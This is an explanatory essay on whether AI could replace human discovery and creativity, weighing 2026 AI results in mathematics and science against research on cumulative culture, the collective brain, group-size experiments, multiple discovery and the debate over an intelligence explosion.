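# Could AI replace human discovery and creativity, and must it outperform one person or all of humanity?

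## What replacing human discovery and creativity would mean

People add to what humanity knows, uses and enjoys through discovery and creative work, such as finding a new catalyst, proving a theorem or composing a quartet. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of this work. Whether it could replace the people who do it depends partly on how capable it is, and partly on what "replace" means and whether the AI has to outperform one person or all of humanity.

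Most psychologists define creativity by its product, which must be both new and valuable. A random string of letters is new but worthless, so it is not creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that the word applies to scientific theories, inventions and solutions to mathematical puzzles as well as to paintings. "Discovery" is a looser term, which in the encyclopedia's *Scientific Discovery* ranges from a single moment of insight to any successful scientific work. A working definition that covers both is output that is new and valuable, where the value may lie in its being true, useful or beautiful. Some philosophers add other conditions, such as that an agent must have produced the thing. Those conditions affect whether a machine's output counts as creative more than whether it replaces a person's.

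### Language models, agents and copies

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a program that takes text and gives, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson 2026) explains how engineers build one. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random, so the output is gibberish. They then run text through it, typically from the internet, and after each batch they adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. (Formally, they reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word.) In a small demonstration on Shakespeare, a model's continuation of "to be or not" was noise after 200 such steps and passable imitation after 2,400.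 A second stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into a system that can answer questions, write code and do mathematics.

Williamson argues that very good next-word prediction requires some sort of understanding, whatever one thinks is going on inside the machine. His example is a page from an algebraic geometry textbook with one symbol hidden in the middle of a proof. A reader has to follow the geometry to name the symbol with near certainty rather than guess. A task that sounds so simple might therefore yield theorems. But people wrote the great majority of the text that teaches the model to predict.

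An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment, and works toward a goal over many steps. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) writes that assistants only react to requests, while agents break a large objective into smaller ones and may divide the work among several sub-agents. In the most autonomous arrangement that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes, a researcher provides a question and a rough plan, and the agent formalises ideas, writes programs, runs experiments, records the results and revises the plan for hours or days. The researcher still guides the work, checks the results and decides which are worth publishing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

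Training a large model is expensive, but the result is a file of parameters. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run a thousand copies in parallel, whereas a human researcher can't be copied. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single problems. Whether a thousand copies of one model have the strengths of a thousand different people is a separate question.

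As of December 2026, AI does first-rate mathematical research and a growing amount of work in other sciences. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of mathematical problems in October. In physics, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for putting the Standard Model of particle physics on a discrete grid, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work; physicists are still contesting a quantum theory of gravity that another researcher developed with the same model. Robotic laboratories choose, run and analyse experiments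 within domains that people have defined, and related AI systems generate images, music and video. King judged in August that no system yet matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. The autumn's results have made the judgment about depth out of date, at least in mathematics. The judgment about autonomy looks sounder, because VentureBeat found at the end of November that people were still setting the agenda, supplying the initial strategies and interpreting the results.

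### Tasks, jobs and the whole process

People use "replace" to mean three different things. An AI may take over a task, such as proving a lemma or drawing an illustration, while a person does the rest. It may take over a job, doing everything an employer or the public relied on one person to do. Or it may carry on the whole process of discovery or creation without people, choosing the questions, answering them, judging the answers and building on them.

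Machines took over some research tasks long ago. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. King grades scientific AI on a scale from 0 to 5 that starts near this point. At level 1, a system performs one bounded task. At level 3, it selects and runs experiments within a question that people have fixed. At level 5, it finds important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and produces knowledge with no human intervention. The scale measures only autonomy, not the worth of the results. Important discoveries are possible at level 3, and a machine that does all the research by itself at level 5 could still turn out trivial or mistaken work. The scale also doesn't cover whole jobs, which combine research with much other work.

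A mathematician's work shows how much replacing a task can differ from replacing a job or a process. Proving theorems is the task outsiders think of first, and AI has gone a long way toward taking it over. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a February 2026 test in which eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research. They had a proof of about five pages for each problem but had not yet published the proofs. Two commercial systems did poorly, but an agent from Google DeepMind solved six of the ten. By August, many mathematicians were routinely using ChatGPT and Claude for help with proofs, according to *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026).

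Finishing a task does not always deliver what people wanted from it. Avigad tells of a group, mostly early-career researchers, that had spent almost two years on a proof by Maryna Viazovska about packing spheres in eight dimensions, translating it into a language that a computer can check. A company, Math Inc., then completed the translation with its own agent. Since nobody had doubted the theorem, Avigad calls the translation by itself "close to worthless". The group had wanted to understand the result better and to build a library for later work, and AI-generated proofs tend to be wordy and narrow. (The company has since promised to help revise the code.)

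Avigad says universities employ mathematicians because students major in the subject and because engineering, business and computer science students need courses in it. Students would still need those courses even if an AI could prove every theorem. But mathematicians could also lose their jobs while much of their work remained undone. If engineering students learn to solve their problems with AI and their departments stop paying for mathematics courses, universities will cut those jobs even if no AI can mentor a doctoral student. Colleagues remind Avigad that professional chess players survive although programs beat them all. This gives him little comfort because schools do not require every child to study chess, as they do mathematics.

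People may also leave a job because they expect AI to take it over. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to continue in academic mathematics. The survey spread through colleagues, department mailing lists and word of mouth, so the figure may not hold for the whole profession.

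A machine could prove theorems without carrying out the whole process of mathematics. Hadari and Koberda distinguish the stock of established results from three other things: understanding the results, making sense of them, and "figuring out". Making sense of results means fitting them into the rest of mathematics and revising the rest where necessary. Figuring out means finding the concepts that make a confused subject open to inquiry in the first place. If two organisations certified a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would have good grounds for accepting the theorem, but they would still have to work out why the argument succeeds and where else its ideas might lead. Williamson traces this gap between accepting a theorem and understanding its proof back some fifty years, to the four colour theorem, whose proof ended with a computer checking thousands of cases.

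*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies the human contribution as the capacity to judge, imagine and understand. That fairly describes how people and machines divide the work today, but the division may not last. Avigad sees AI already moving toward insight, analogy and generalisation. Hadari and Koberda go further and consider a future in which human mathematicians can never reach the research frontier, even with AI's help. They argue that people should still do mathematics in that future, but the frontier would advance without them.

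It may be hard to tell when AI has replaced human discovery and creativity. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, note that people supervised earlier computer discoveries, so a sceptic can class them all as human work done with a tool. A sceptic could say the same of much of what AI did in 2026, but the argument becomes less convincing as the human part shrinks toward choosing a goal and typing a request.

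### Substitutes, complements and nonrival ideas

Economists call AI a substitute for a worker if cheaper AI lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if cheaper AI raises it. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives self-checkout machines as an example of a substitute for cashiers, and autopilots as an example of a complement to pilots.

Even researchers are unsure whether AI will reduce or increase demand for their work. One mathematician in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues imagined an administrator choosing between giving a professor access to AI and hiring a postdoctoral researcher, who would cost twenty times as much, and did not trust the administrator to choose well. Another thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because more of them would be needed to keep up with the AI.

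Employment in research can grow even as AI does more of each project, if AI makes research cheaper and buyers want much more of it as a result. The effect on pay depends partly on which tasks AI takes over. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that a technology can raise specialists' pay when it handles the parts of their job that need less expertise, but can lower it when it makes their skill available to everyone.

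Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use limits another's. A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, so the second-best surgeon in a city still has patients. Ideas are nonrival, because any number of people can use one, such as Pythagoras's theorem, at the same time without using it up. The second person to find a theorem or a drug therefore adds much less than the first. An AI that reliably makes discoveries first could displace human discoverers more completely than a superb surgeon displaces other surgeons.

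Nonrivalry helps people too, since they can build on whatever an AI finds. The Riemann proof first appeared as some 17 million lines of code, and within a week Luke Sernau and collaborators had produced a version of roughly 76,000 lines. Novels and songs are also nonrival, but an hour spent on one can't be spent on another, so a machine's novel competes with a human one for readers. A trained model's parameters are nonrival as well, but it runs on chips, which are rival.

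### One person or all of humanity

Whether AI could replace human discovery and creativity also depends on whom it must outperform. The individual standard asks whether an AI does better than one person, who may be average, expert or the best alive. King applied this standard when he compared AI systems with a first-rate human scientist. The collective standard asks whether an AI does better than a large group of people working together, up to all of humanity. Definitions of artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains) differ in which standard they use. Someone might prefer the collective standard for mathematics because Williamson pictures the subject as a conversation stretching over millennia, and no single person has carried that on. The choice matters because an AI could outperform every living mathematician individually and still achieve less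 than they achieve together.

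## How human culture is built by many contributors

People achieve more together than alone largely because they learn from one another. Foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Four of the seven tools had no other use. Probably no one worked all this out alone, and no one had to, because each generation could learn the method from its elders and improve a step or two. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge, skills and art that grow over generations in this way.

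Some researchers go further and argue for the collective brain thesis, which holds that a society's inventiveness depends more on how many people are connected and learning from each other than on individual talent. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) contrasts this with the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption in psychology and neuroscience that people are creative because of the raw power of individual brains. In Yong's *United We Improve* (2013), Henrich says that for producing complex tools, "it's better to be social than smart". He gives the example of Neanderthals, whose tools may have been simple because they lived in smaller and more scattered groups. Many scientists had taken those tools as a sign of low intelligence.

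Almost everyone agrees that people build on earlier work, but they disagree about whether how many people there are and how connected they are matter more than talent. Discussions of this question usually begin with Henrich's 2004 model.

### A model of copying and improvement

The model describes a group of *N* people who differ in some skill, such as making nets. Learners find the most skilled person and try to copy that person. Most of them fall short, because they see only what the expert does and have to guess at the rest. A few end up better than the expert, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that worked. The next learners copy the best of these few, so the group keeps the rare improvement and forgets the common failures. Henrich's formula for one round of this is:

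Change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *a* is the loss in copying, or how far below the expert the most common result falls, *b* is the spread of results, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution Henrich uses, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to the use of AI and gives some examples. Creative writing is hard to copy and gives varied results, so *a* and *b* are both high. Advanced mathematics is also hard to learn, but novices tend to make similar errors, so *a* is high and *b* is low.

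The formula combines three quantities. In a group of *N*, the most skilled person is on average *b* ln *N* above the group's mean. When learners copy this person, their most common result is *a* below that person's skill. The learners' mean is 0.577*b* above their most common result because the distribution of their results has a long upper tail.

The change in skill is zero when ln *N* = *a*/*b* − 0.577, so the smallest group that avoids loss is *N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577). If *a*/*b* is 6, *N*\* is about 226 people. A larger group improves from one generation to the next, and a smaller one slowly loses the skill even though every learner copies the best person available. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, to about 1,670 people when *a*/*b* is 8 and about 4,550 when it is 9.

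In the formula, a group's improvement depends on the logarithm of its size, so each doubling adds the same amount, 0.69*b* per generation, whether the group grows from 1,000 people to 2,000 or from one million to two million. The group also improves faster when people differ more in what they make of the same demonstration, provided that learners can tell who did well. *N* counts only people who learn from one another, so a large population of isolated villages may have a small *N*.

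### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By his account, they had only about 24 when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had apparently stopped using some tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was fifteen to one, and bone tools then vanished from the record. Over the same period, the stone tools became somewhat finer.

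In the model, isolation can make hard skills decline while easier ones keep improving. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, as in Henrich's illustration, a hard skill with *a*/*b* = 8 goes from gaining 0.87*b* per generation to losing 0.52*b*. An easier skill with *a*/*b* = 6 keeps improving, at about half its former rate. Other archaeologists had suggested that the missing tools weren't worth having in the cold, wet climate. Henrich replied that the Fuegians lived in a similar but harsher place and used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn-bark canoes.

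Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its application. They pointed to studies in which children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. If learners copy only their parents, or only whatever is most common, group size has no effect on skill. They also found the archaeology unpersuasive. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easily made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. The critics also found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food running short. Only two of these linked larger populations to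 more complex tools.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*. This slows change, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. They also objected that most of the negative studies had used census counts, although the groups traded and mixed with their neighbours and so had a much larger *N*.

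The reply about parents seems right, since a little copying of skilled people is enough to restore the effect. The reply about census counts is fair too, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody knows how many people shared knowledge in the distant past. On Tasmania, Henrich and colleagues deferred their answer to a separate paper and said that little depended on the case. Tasmania is weak support for the collective brain, because the objection about bone points still stands and *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) adds that the model works as claimed only if one assumes implausibly high levels of skill.

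The mixed results from other societies are weaker evidence against the role of population size than they seem. In *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi point out that population size limits what a group can maintain, while the environment affects what it needs. A large group in an easy climate may have a simple tool kit because it doesn't need a complicated one.

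### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of counting ancient populations. The earliest, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, were by Caldwell and Millen, who had groups of four build towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay and replaced the members one at a time to simulate generations. Later generations built taller towers.

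In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, as Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and fishing net, then had 15 rounds to make one or the other. The net earned more but was harder to make. Larger groups were less likely to let either tool deteriorate and more likely to improve it. By the last round, only the arrowhead survived in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen.

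Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed these figures and argued that the larger groups had done worse. A group loses the net only if every member gives it up, so by luck alone a group of sixteen should keep it more often than a pair. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a student working alone would have had an 80% chance of ending with the arrowhead. Chance would then leave 64% of pairs (0.8²) but only about 3% of groups of sixteen (0.8¹⁶) without a net-maker, and the results fit those odds well. He added, correctly, that this is the theory's own mechanism, but the exchange narrows what the experiment shows. The larger groups kept the net because they had more chances to include someone who could make it. Their individual members were not clearly better at the task, since the difference could easily have been chance.

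*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments that varied how many people from the previous generation a learner could watch. In an image-editing task, learners who could watch five people improved over ten generations, and learners who could watch only one did not. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined, but faster among learners with one teacher. In the last generation of both experiments, the participants with five teachers all outperformed those with one.

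Having more teachers does not always help. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had 543 people make paper planes in chains of eight generations. Each person first inspected the planes of one, two or four people from the generation before. With one teacher, the average flight grew by 1.21 metres from the first generation to the last. With two or four, it hardly changed. The larger groups did produce better planes to copy at the start, but learners copied them less faithfully, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind. Fay and colleagues had made everyone look at every plane, whereas participants in the earlier experiments could pick out the most successful person and ignore the rest. Numbers seem to help mainly when learners have a good way to find the best work. (People who worked alone did about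 as well as the one-teacher chains, but each of them built eight planes.)

Derex and Mesoudi counted five experiments, from four research groups, that found a benefit from larger groups, along with a couple of contrary results. They also noted that many of the experiments let people combine ideas from several teachers. Henrich's model leaves this out, although it makes a considerable difference.

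### Why too much contact can hurt

In the model, more contact between people has the same effect as a larger population, because each learner has more people to choose from when deciding whom to copy. But inventions often combine things that developed separately. A wheelbarrow combines a lever with a wheel, and if everyone has copied the best lever-maker, perhaps nobody has developed a wheel.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with 144 students in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures yielded a new ingredient, and each new ingredient led to a separate line of discoveries. Going beyond the third level of either line required the third-level ingredients of both.

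In twelve of the groups, everyone saw the results of all five other members after every attempt. Each of the other twelve groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, students saw only their partner's results. After that, individual members briefly visited other pairs.

The fully connected groups did better at first. Their members usually adopted a profitable new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one line. They reached their best remedy after 35 attempts on average and then stopped improving. None of the twelve fully connected groups found both third-level ingredients, but seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven combined them. In three of the five that failed, every pair had happened to follow the same line. The other two ran out of time or their members copied one another too soon.

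Copying was very easy in this game, so isolated pairs were unlikely to lose what they had found. That risk is greater outside the laboratory. Derex and Mesoudi report that in models with both loss and recombination, progress is fastest at intermediate levels of contact, and they suspect that skills which are hard to learn need closer contact than easy ones. A group therefore gains less from its size when its members all know the same things.

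### Simultaneous discovery and star scientists

These experiments used ordinary students and simple games, so they can't show whether progress in physics or medicine depended on a few unusual people. The history of science gives more direct but mixed evidence.

If many people are in a position to make a discovery, several of them should sometimes make it independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and argued that inventions come when the surrounding culture has supplied their ingredients, regardless of which individuals are alive.

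The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He thought many apparently solitary discoveries would also have been multiple if rivals had not dropped the work on hearing that someone had finished it. Merton still believed in genius, but he saw a genius as someone who does the work of many other scientists, each of whom would have done some part of it. In about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses, Merton and Barber found 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned others had also made. It had taken 30 other scientists, some of them great themselves, to match those 32.

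A list of multiples can't show how often discoveries are multiple, because it leaves out discoveries made by only one person. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979) that the pattern of many pairs, fewer triples and very few larger sets is roughly what chance would produce if many people each had a small probability of success. The ratio of triples to pairs in Merton's figures would imply an average of about 0.85 discoverers per possible discovery. At that average, 21% of possible discoveries would have two or more discoverers, 36% would have one, and 43% would have none in the period. This is a rough calculation from one ratio, but it shows that hundreds of multiples are compatible with a good deal of luck about who was working on what. The lists also count similar discoveries as identical.

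Scientific output is very unevenly spread. Lotka (1926) found in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* that the number of authors with *n* papers falls off roughly as 1/*n*². If that held exactly and nobody published more than 100 papers, about 61% of authors would publish only one, and the 6% with ten or more would account for about 45% of all papers.

Counting papers is a poor way to judge their importance, so Jonathan and Stephen Cole looked at citations. *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) disputed the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's claim that science advances largely through the work of mediocre people. The Coles found that physicists, including those whose own papers had little influence, mostly cited work by a small elite. They suggested that science might progress as fast with far fewer scientists, but that goes beyond their evidence. Citations miss the instrument-builders,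 students and referees who contribute to a famous paper, and well-known scientists attract credit partly because they are well known. A smaller profession might also have produced a weaker elite, since the best of 1,000 people is usually better than the best of 100.

A better test is what happens when a leading scientist dies suddenly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly in mid-career. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover, so the stars had contributed something their colleagues couldn't readily replace. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 stars who had died. Former collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders, some of whom had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star,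 published roughly 8% more. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and the fields often changed direction.

### How much one person adds

A work of art depends more on its particular creator than a scientific discovery does. Another naturalist published natural selection alongside Darwin, but nobody else was about to write *Emma*. Jane Austen inherited the novel as a form and much of her technique, so her work belongs to cumulative culture as much as an arrow does, but that culture didn't make any particular one of her novels likely. The case for the collective brain rests mostly on tools and techniques, and we can learn less about art from research on group size. Derex and Mesoudi cite a study that found no sign that folk tales are more complex in larger populations. They reply that the theory never predicted that they would be, because a more complicated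 story isn't necessarily a better one.

In discovery, most people add very little individually and a few add a great deal, but others are often close behind those few. Henrich's model, which emphasizes group size, gives the same result. In the model, a group of 1,000 with *a*/*b* = 6 gains about 1.49*b* per generation. Losing a person at random lowers the next generation's average skill by about *b*/1,000. Losing the best person before anyone has copied them lowers it by about *b*, because learners must copy the second best instead. That loss is a thousand times as large, but it is only two-thirds of a generation's progress, and the group then improves at the same rate as before. The delay is short because 999 other people practise the same skill. On a problem that only two or three people in the world are working on, losing one of them could delay progress by decades.

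## The argument that AI must be compared with humanity as a whole

Several writers think the individual standard sets AI against the wrong opponent. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humanity's achievements in science, technology and art come from many people working together over generations.
2. The tests that AI passes compare it with individual people.
3. So passing those tests does not show that AI can replace what humanity does.

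The conclusion is only about evidence, so an AI might be able to replace human science even if its exam results don't show it. Some of these writers also claim that AI will not or cannot surpass humanity, but that claim needs more support than these two premises.

Most of them were also arguing against an "intelligence explosion" rather than replacement in general. In that scenario, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until machines far exceed human intelligence. But an AI that took over research gradually, over thirty years, would replace human scientists without any explosion, so even a successful argument against the explosion may not apply to replacement.

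### Brains and civilisation

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, defended the first premise in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He wrote that human intelligence is largely "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", by which he meant books, computers, mathematics and science. He pointed out that children who grow up in the wild without human company can't acquire language later. He also argued that if the brain determined how well people solve problems, those with extraordinary IQs would be taking over the world, and they aren't. Chollet accepted that civilisation might eventually produce an AI more intelligent than any one person, but he thought that this AI, like a single human being, couldn't design something more intelligent than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute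 (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), placing self-improvement "at the level of human civilization as a whole". De Vries quotes the passage in *Until Its Time Comes* and mostly accepts it.

In a 2010 essay quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, the software engineer Ramez Naam says that greater-than-human intelligences already exist, as groups of people who share computers, software and stores of knowledge. Intel's teams, for example, design microprocessors, and the faster chips go into the computers they use to design the next ones. Intel therefore improves itself, and no employee could do its work alone, yet its growth has slowed. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the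 Singularity?*, Naam calls a machine smarter than a person possible in principle but much further off than enthusiasts believe. Intel is a good example of the first premise but weaker evidence about AI, because people took part in every round of its improvement. If people slowed it down, a company without them might not slow.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding takes this argument furthest. In a passage from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, reproduced in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), he compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and says that the two rule the Earth about equally little. He says a human stands apart because others can train one to become "a well-connected neuron in the collective human brain".

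Yudkowsky's main answer is that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings and belong to a larger system, as Chollet says people do, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. Something about the individual must matter. On feral children, Yudkowsky argues that the part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in someone who never sees, but it doesn't follow that the ability to see was stored in the surroundings. Children have always grown up among other people, so human brains never had to evolve to manage without them. As for people with high IQs, he argues that all human brains share one basic design and differ little in size or speed, so we can't infer from John von Neumann's achievements what a very different kind of mind could do.

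Learning physics takes both individual ability and access to accumulated knowledge. A chimpanzee would not learn physics in a university library, and a human child raised by chimpanzees would not learn it either. The first premise is therefore true if it means that individuals could not have achieved these things alone, but false if it means that individual ability contributes little.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, offers the best answer to the chimpanzee argument. He agrees that individual humans differ from chimpanzees in their ability to learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate. These abilities led to symbolic thought and to technology that builds on earlier technology. But he calls each of these a zero-to-one step, which can happen only once. Biologists can refine what they know, but no refinement will match the move from having no biology to having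 some. Early humans presumably had much the same potential as people today but no science, so the step depended as much on culture as on the brain. Vinding concludes that AI will not be to us what we are to chimpanzees.

There may be other steps of this kind. No human can copy a skill directly into another's head, and something is lost whenever people teach, as in Henrich's model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI systems able to directly share what they learn could have a culture that evolves much faster than ours. But replacement doesn't require such a large gap. A machine that did everything a chemist does, slightly better and for less money, could replace chemists even if they fully understood how it worked.

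Yudkowsky also denied that a civilisation's combined effort always gets further than a single agent can. People built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. His other example is a chess game, Kasparov versus the World, in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains don't combine very efficiently.

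The chess game is the weaker example, since Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents. It shows that one user of a culture can beat many others, at least once. AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games, but Go has fixed rules and a program can always tell who has won. Most sciences are different. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a system can't learn about the world beyond its data by working on itself, and has to test its hypotheses in the outside world. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation, but it doesn't show how many subjects are like Go. Mathematics is like Go to some extent, because a computer can check a proof.

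### What the tests measure

The second premise is central to *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, a February 2026 article by a linguist and a biologist. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object that the usual tests measure whether a machine can write an essay, pass an exam, diagnose a disease or compose music as well as a person. Scientists, they argue, depend on shared methods, peer review, institutions and a language that other people made, so treating AI and humans as competitors on the same terms is "a category error".

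They are right about what such tests measure, but people who take exams also rely on what others discovered. A medical student who passes has used anatomy that other people worked out. A language model uses much of the same inheritance. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call such models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". The cultural ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's name for the process behind cumulative culture. An exam thus compares a person who has the culture with an AI that has much of it, which is roughly fair. Someone who credits a scientist's success to the culture can't then dismiss an AI's success for the same reason.

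Rodriguez Louro and Rodger reply in advance that AI draws on only a narrow part of what humanity has produced. About 80% of online content is in ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000. This is a disadvantage when AI is compared with humanity, but an advantage when it is compared with one scientist, because few scientists can read ten languages. They also point out that people begin learning through touch, movement and shared attention, while a language model learns from text. This objection carries more weight when AI is compared with an individual. Learning through the body probably matters a good deal in surgery or sculpture, but AI's results in mathematics this year suggest that some subjects don't require it.

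Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, gives a more systematic version of the collective premise. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that even a single intelligent agent depends on collective conditions, such as institutions and the passing on of knowledge. He acknowledges that the main difficulty with any such list is that humans are the only example available, so it is hard to separate what every intelligence must have from what humans happen to have. A mathematician needs theorems that earlier mathematicians proved, but this does not show that an intelligent agent must belong to a society, because an AI can get the theorems by reading them.

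Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also claim that AI systems "do not cooperate" and that they "process information in isolation". This is not true of AI agents now, and it may not have been true in February. Evans and colleagues describe agents that start new copies of themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results. Other agents interact on Moltbook, a social network built for them. Evans and colleagues also report that single reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produced what amounted to debates between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and the debates accounted for their advantage on hard problems.

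The February article lists cooperation alongside social bonds and shared moral reasoning. Agents now divide up work and use one another's results, whether or not they form bonds, and it is far from clear that discovery requires bonds. But cooperation does not guarantee a good result. *Superminds Test* (2026) counts a group as collectively intelligent only if it does better than its best member would alone, and agents that never read one another's work are effectively working separately.

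The second premise is also becoming outdated, because some tests no longer compare AI with individuals. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be compared with the attempts of everyone who had tried to prove it, although it is only one problem and the AI worked with a mathematician.

### What "human scale" means

Evans and colleagues accept the first premise but draw a different lesson from it. They say it is unclear what "human scale" means if human intelligence is already collective. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They regard language, writing and bureaucracy as parts of earlier intelligence explosions, each of which created a larger social unit without changing individual brains. They expect the next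 one to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl holds the related view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems.

Starting from the same premise, that intelligence is social, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence, while Evans and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion. The premise doesn't settle the question, because a collective need not consist of people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in a blog post on Chollet's essay, agreed that individuals have not usually gained great influence through intelligence alone. But he added that anyone who could simulate a population of average humans, larger and faster than the real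 one, would speed up scientific discovery. Evans and colleagues give reasons for designing institutions that keep people in the loop, but they also expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological. The rest would not have to be human just because intelligence is social.

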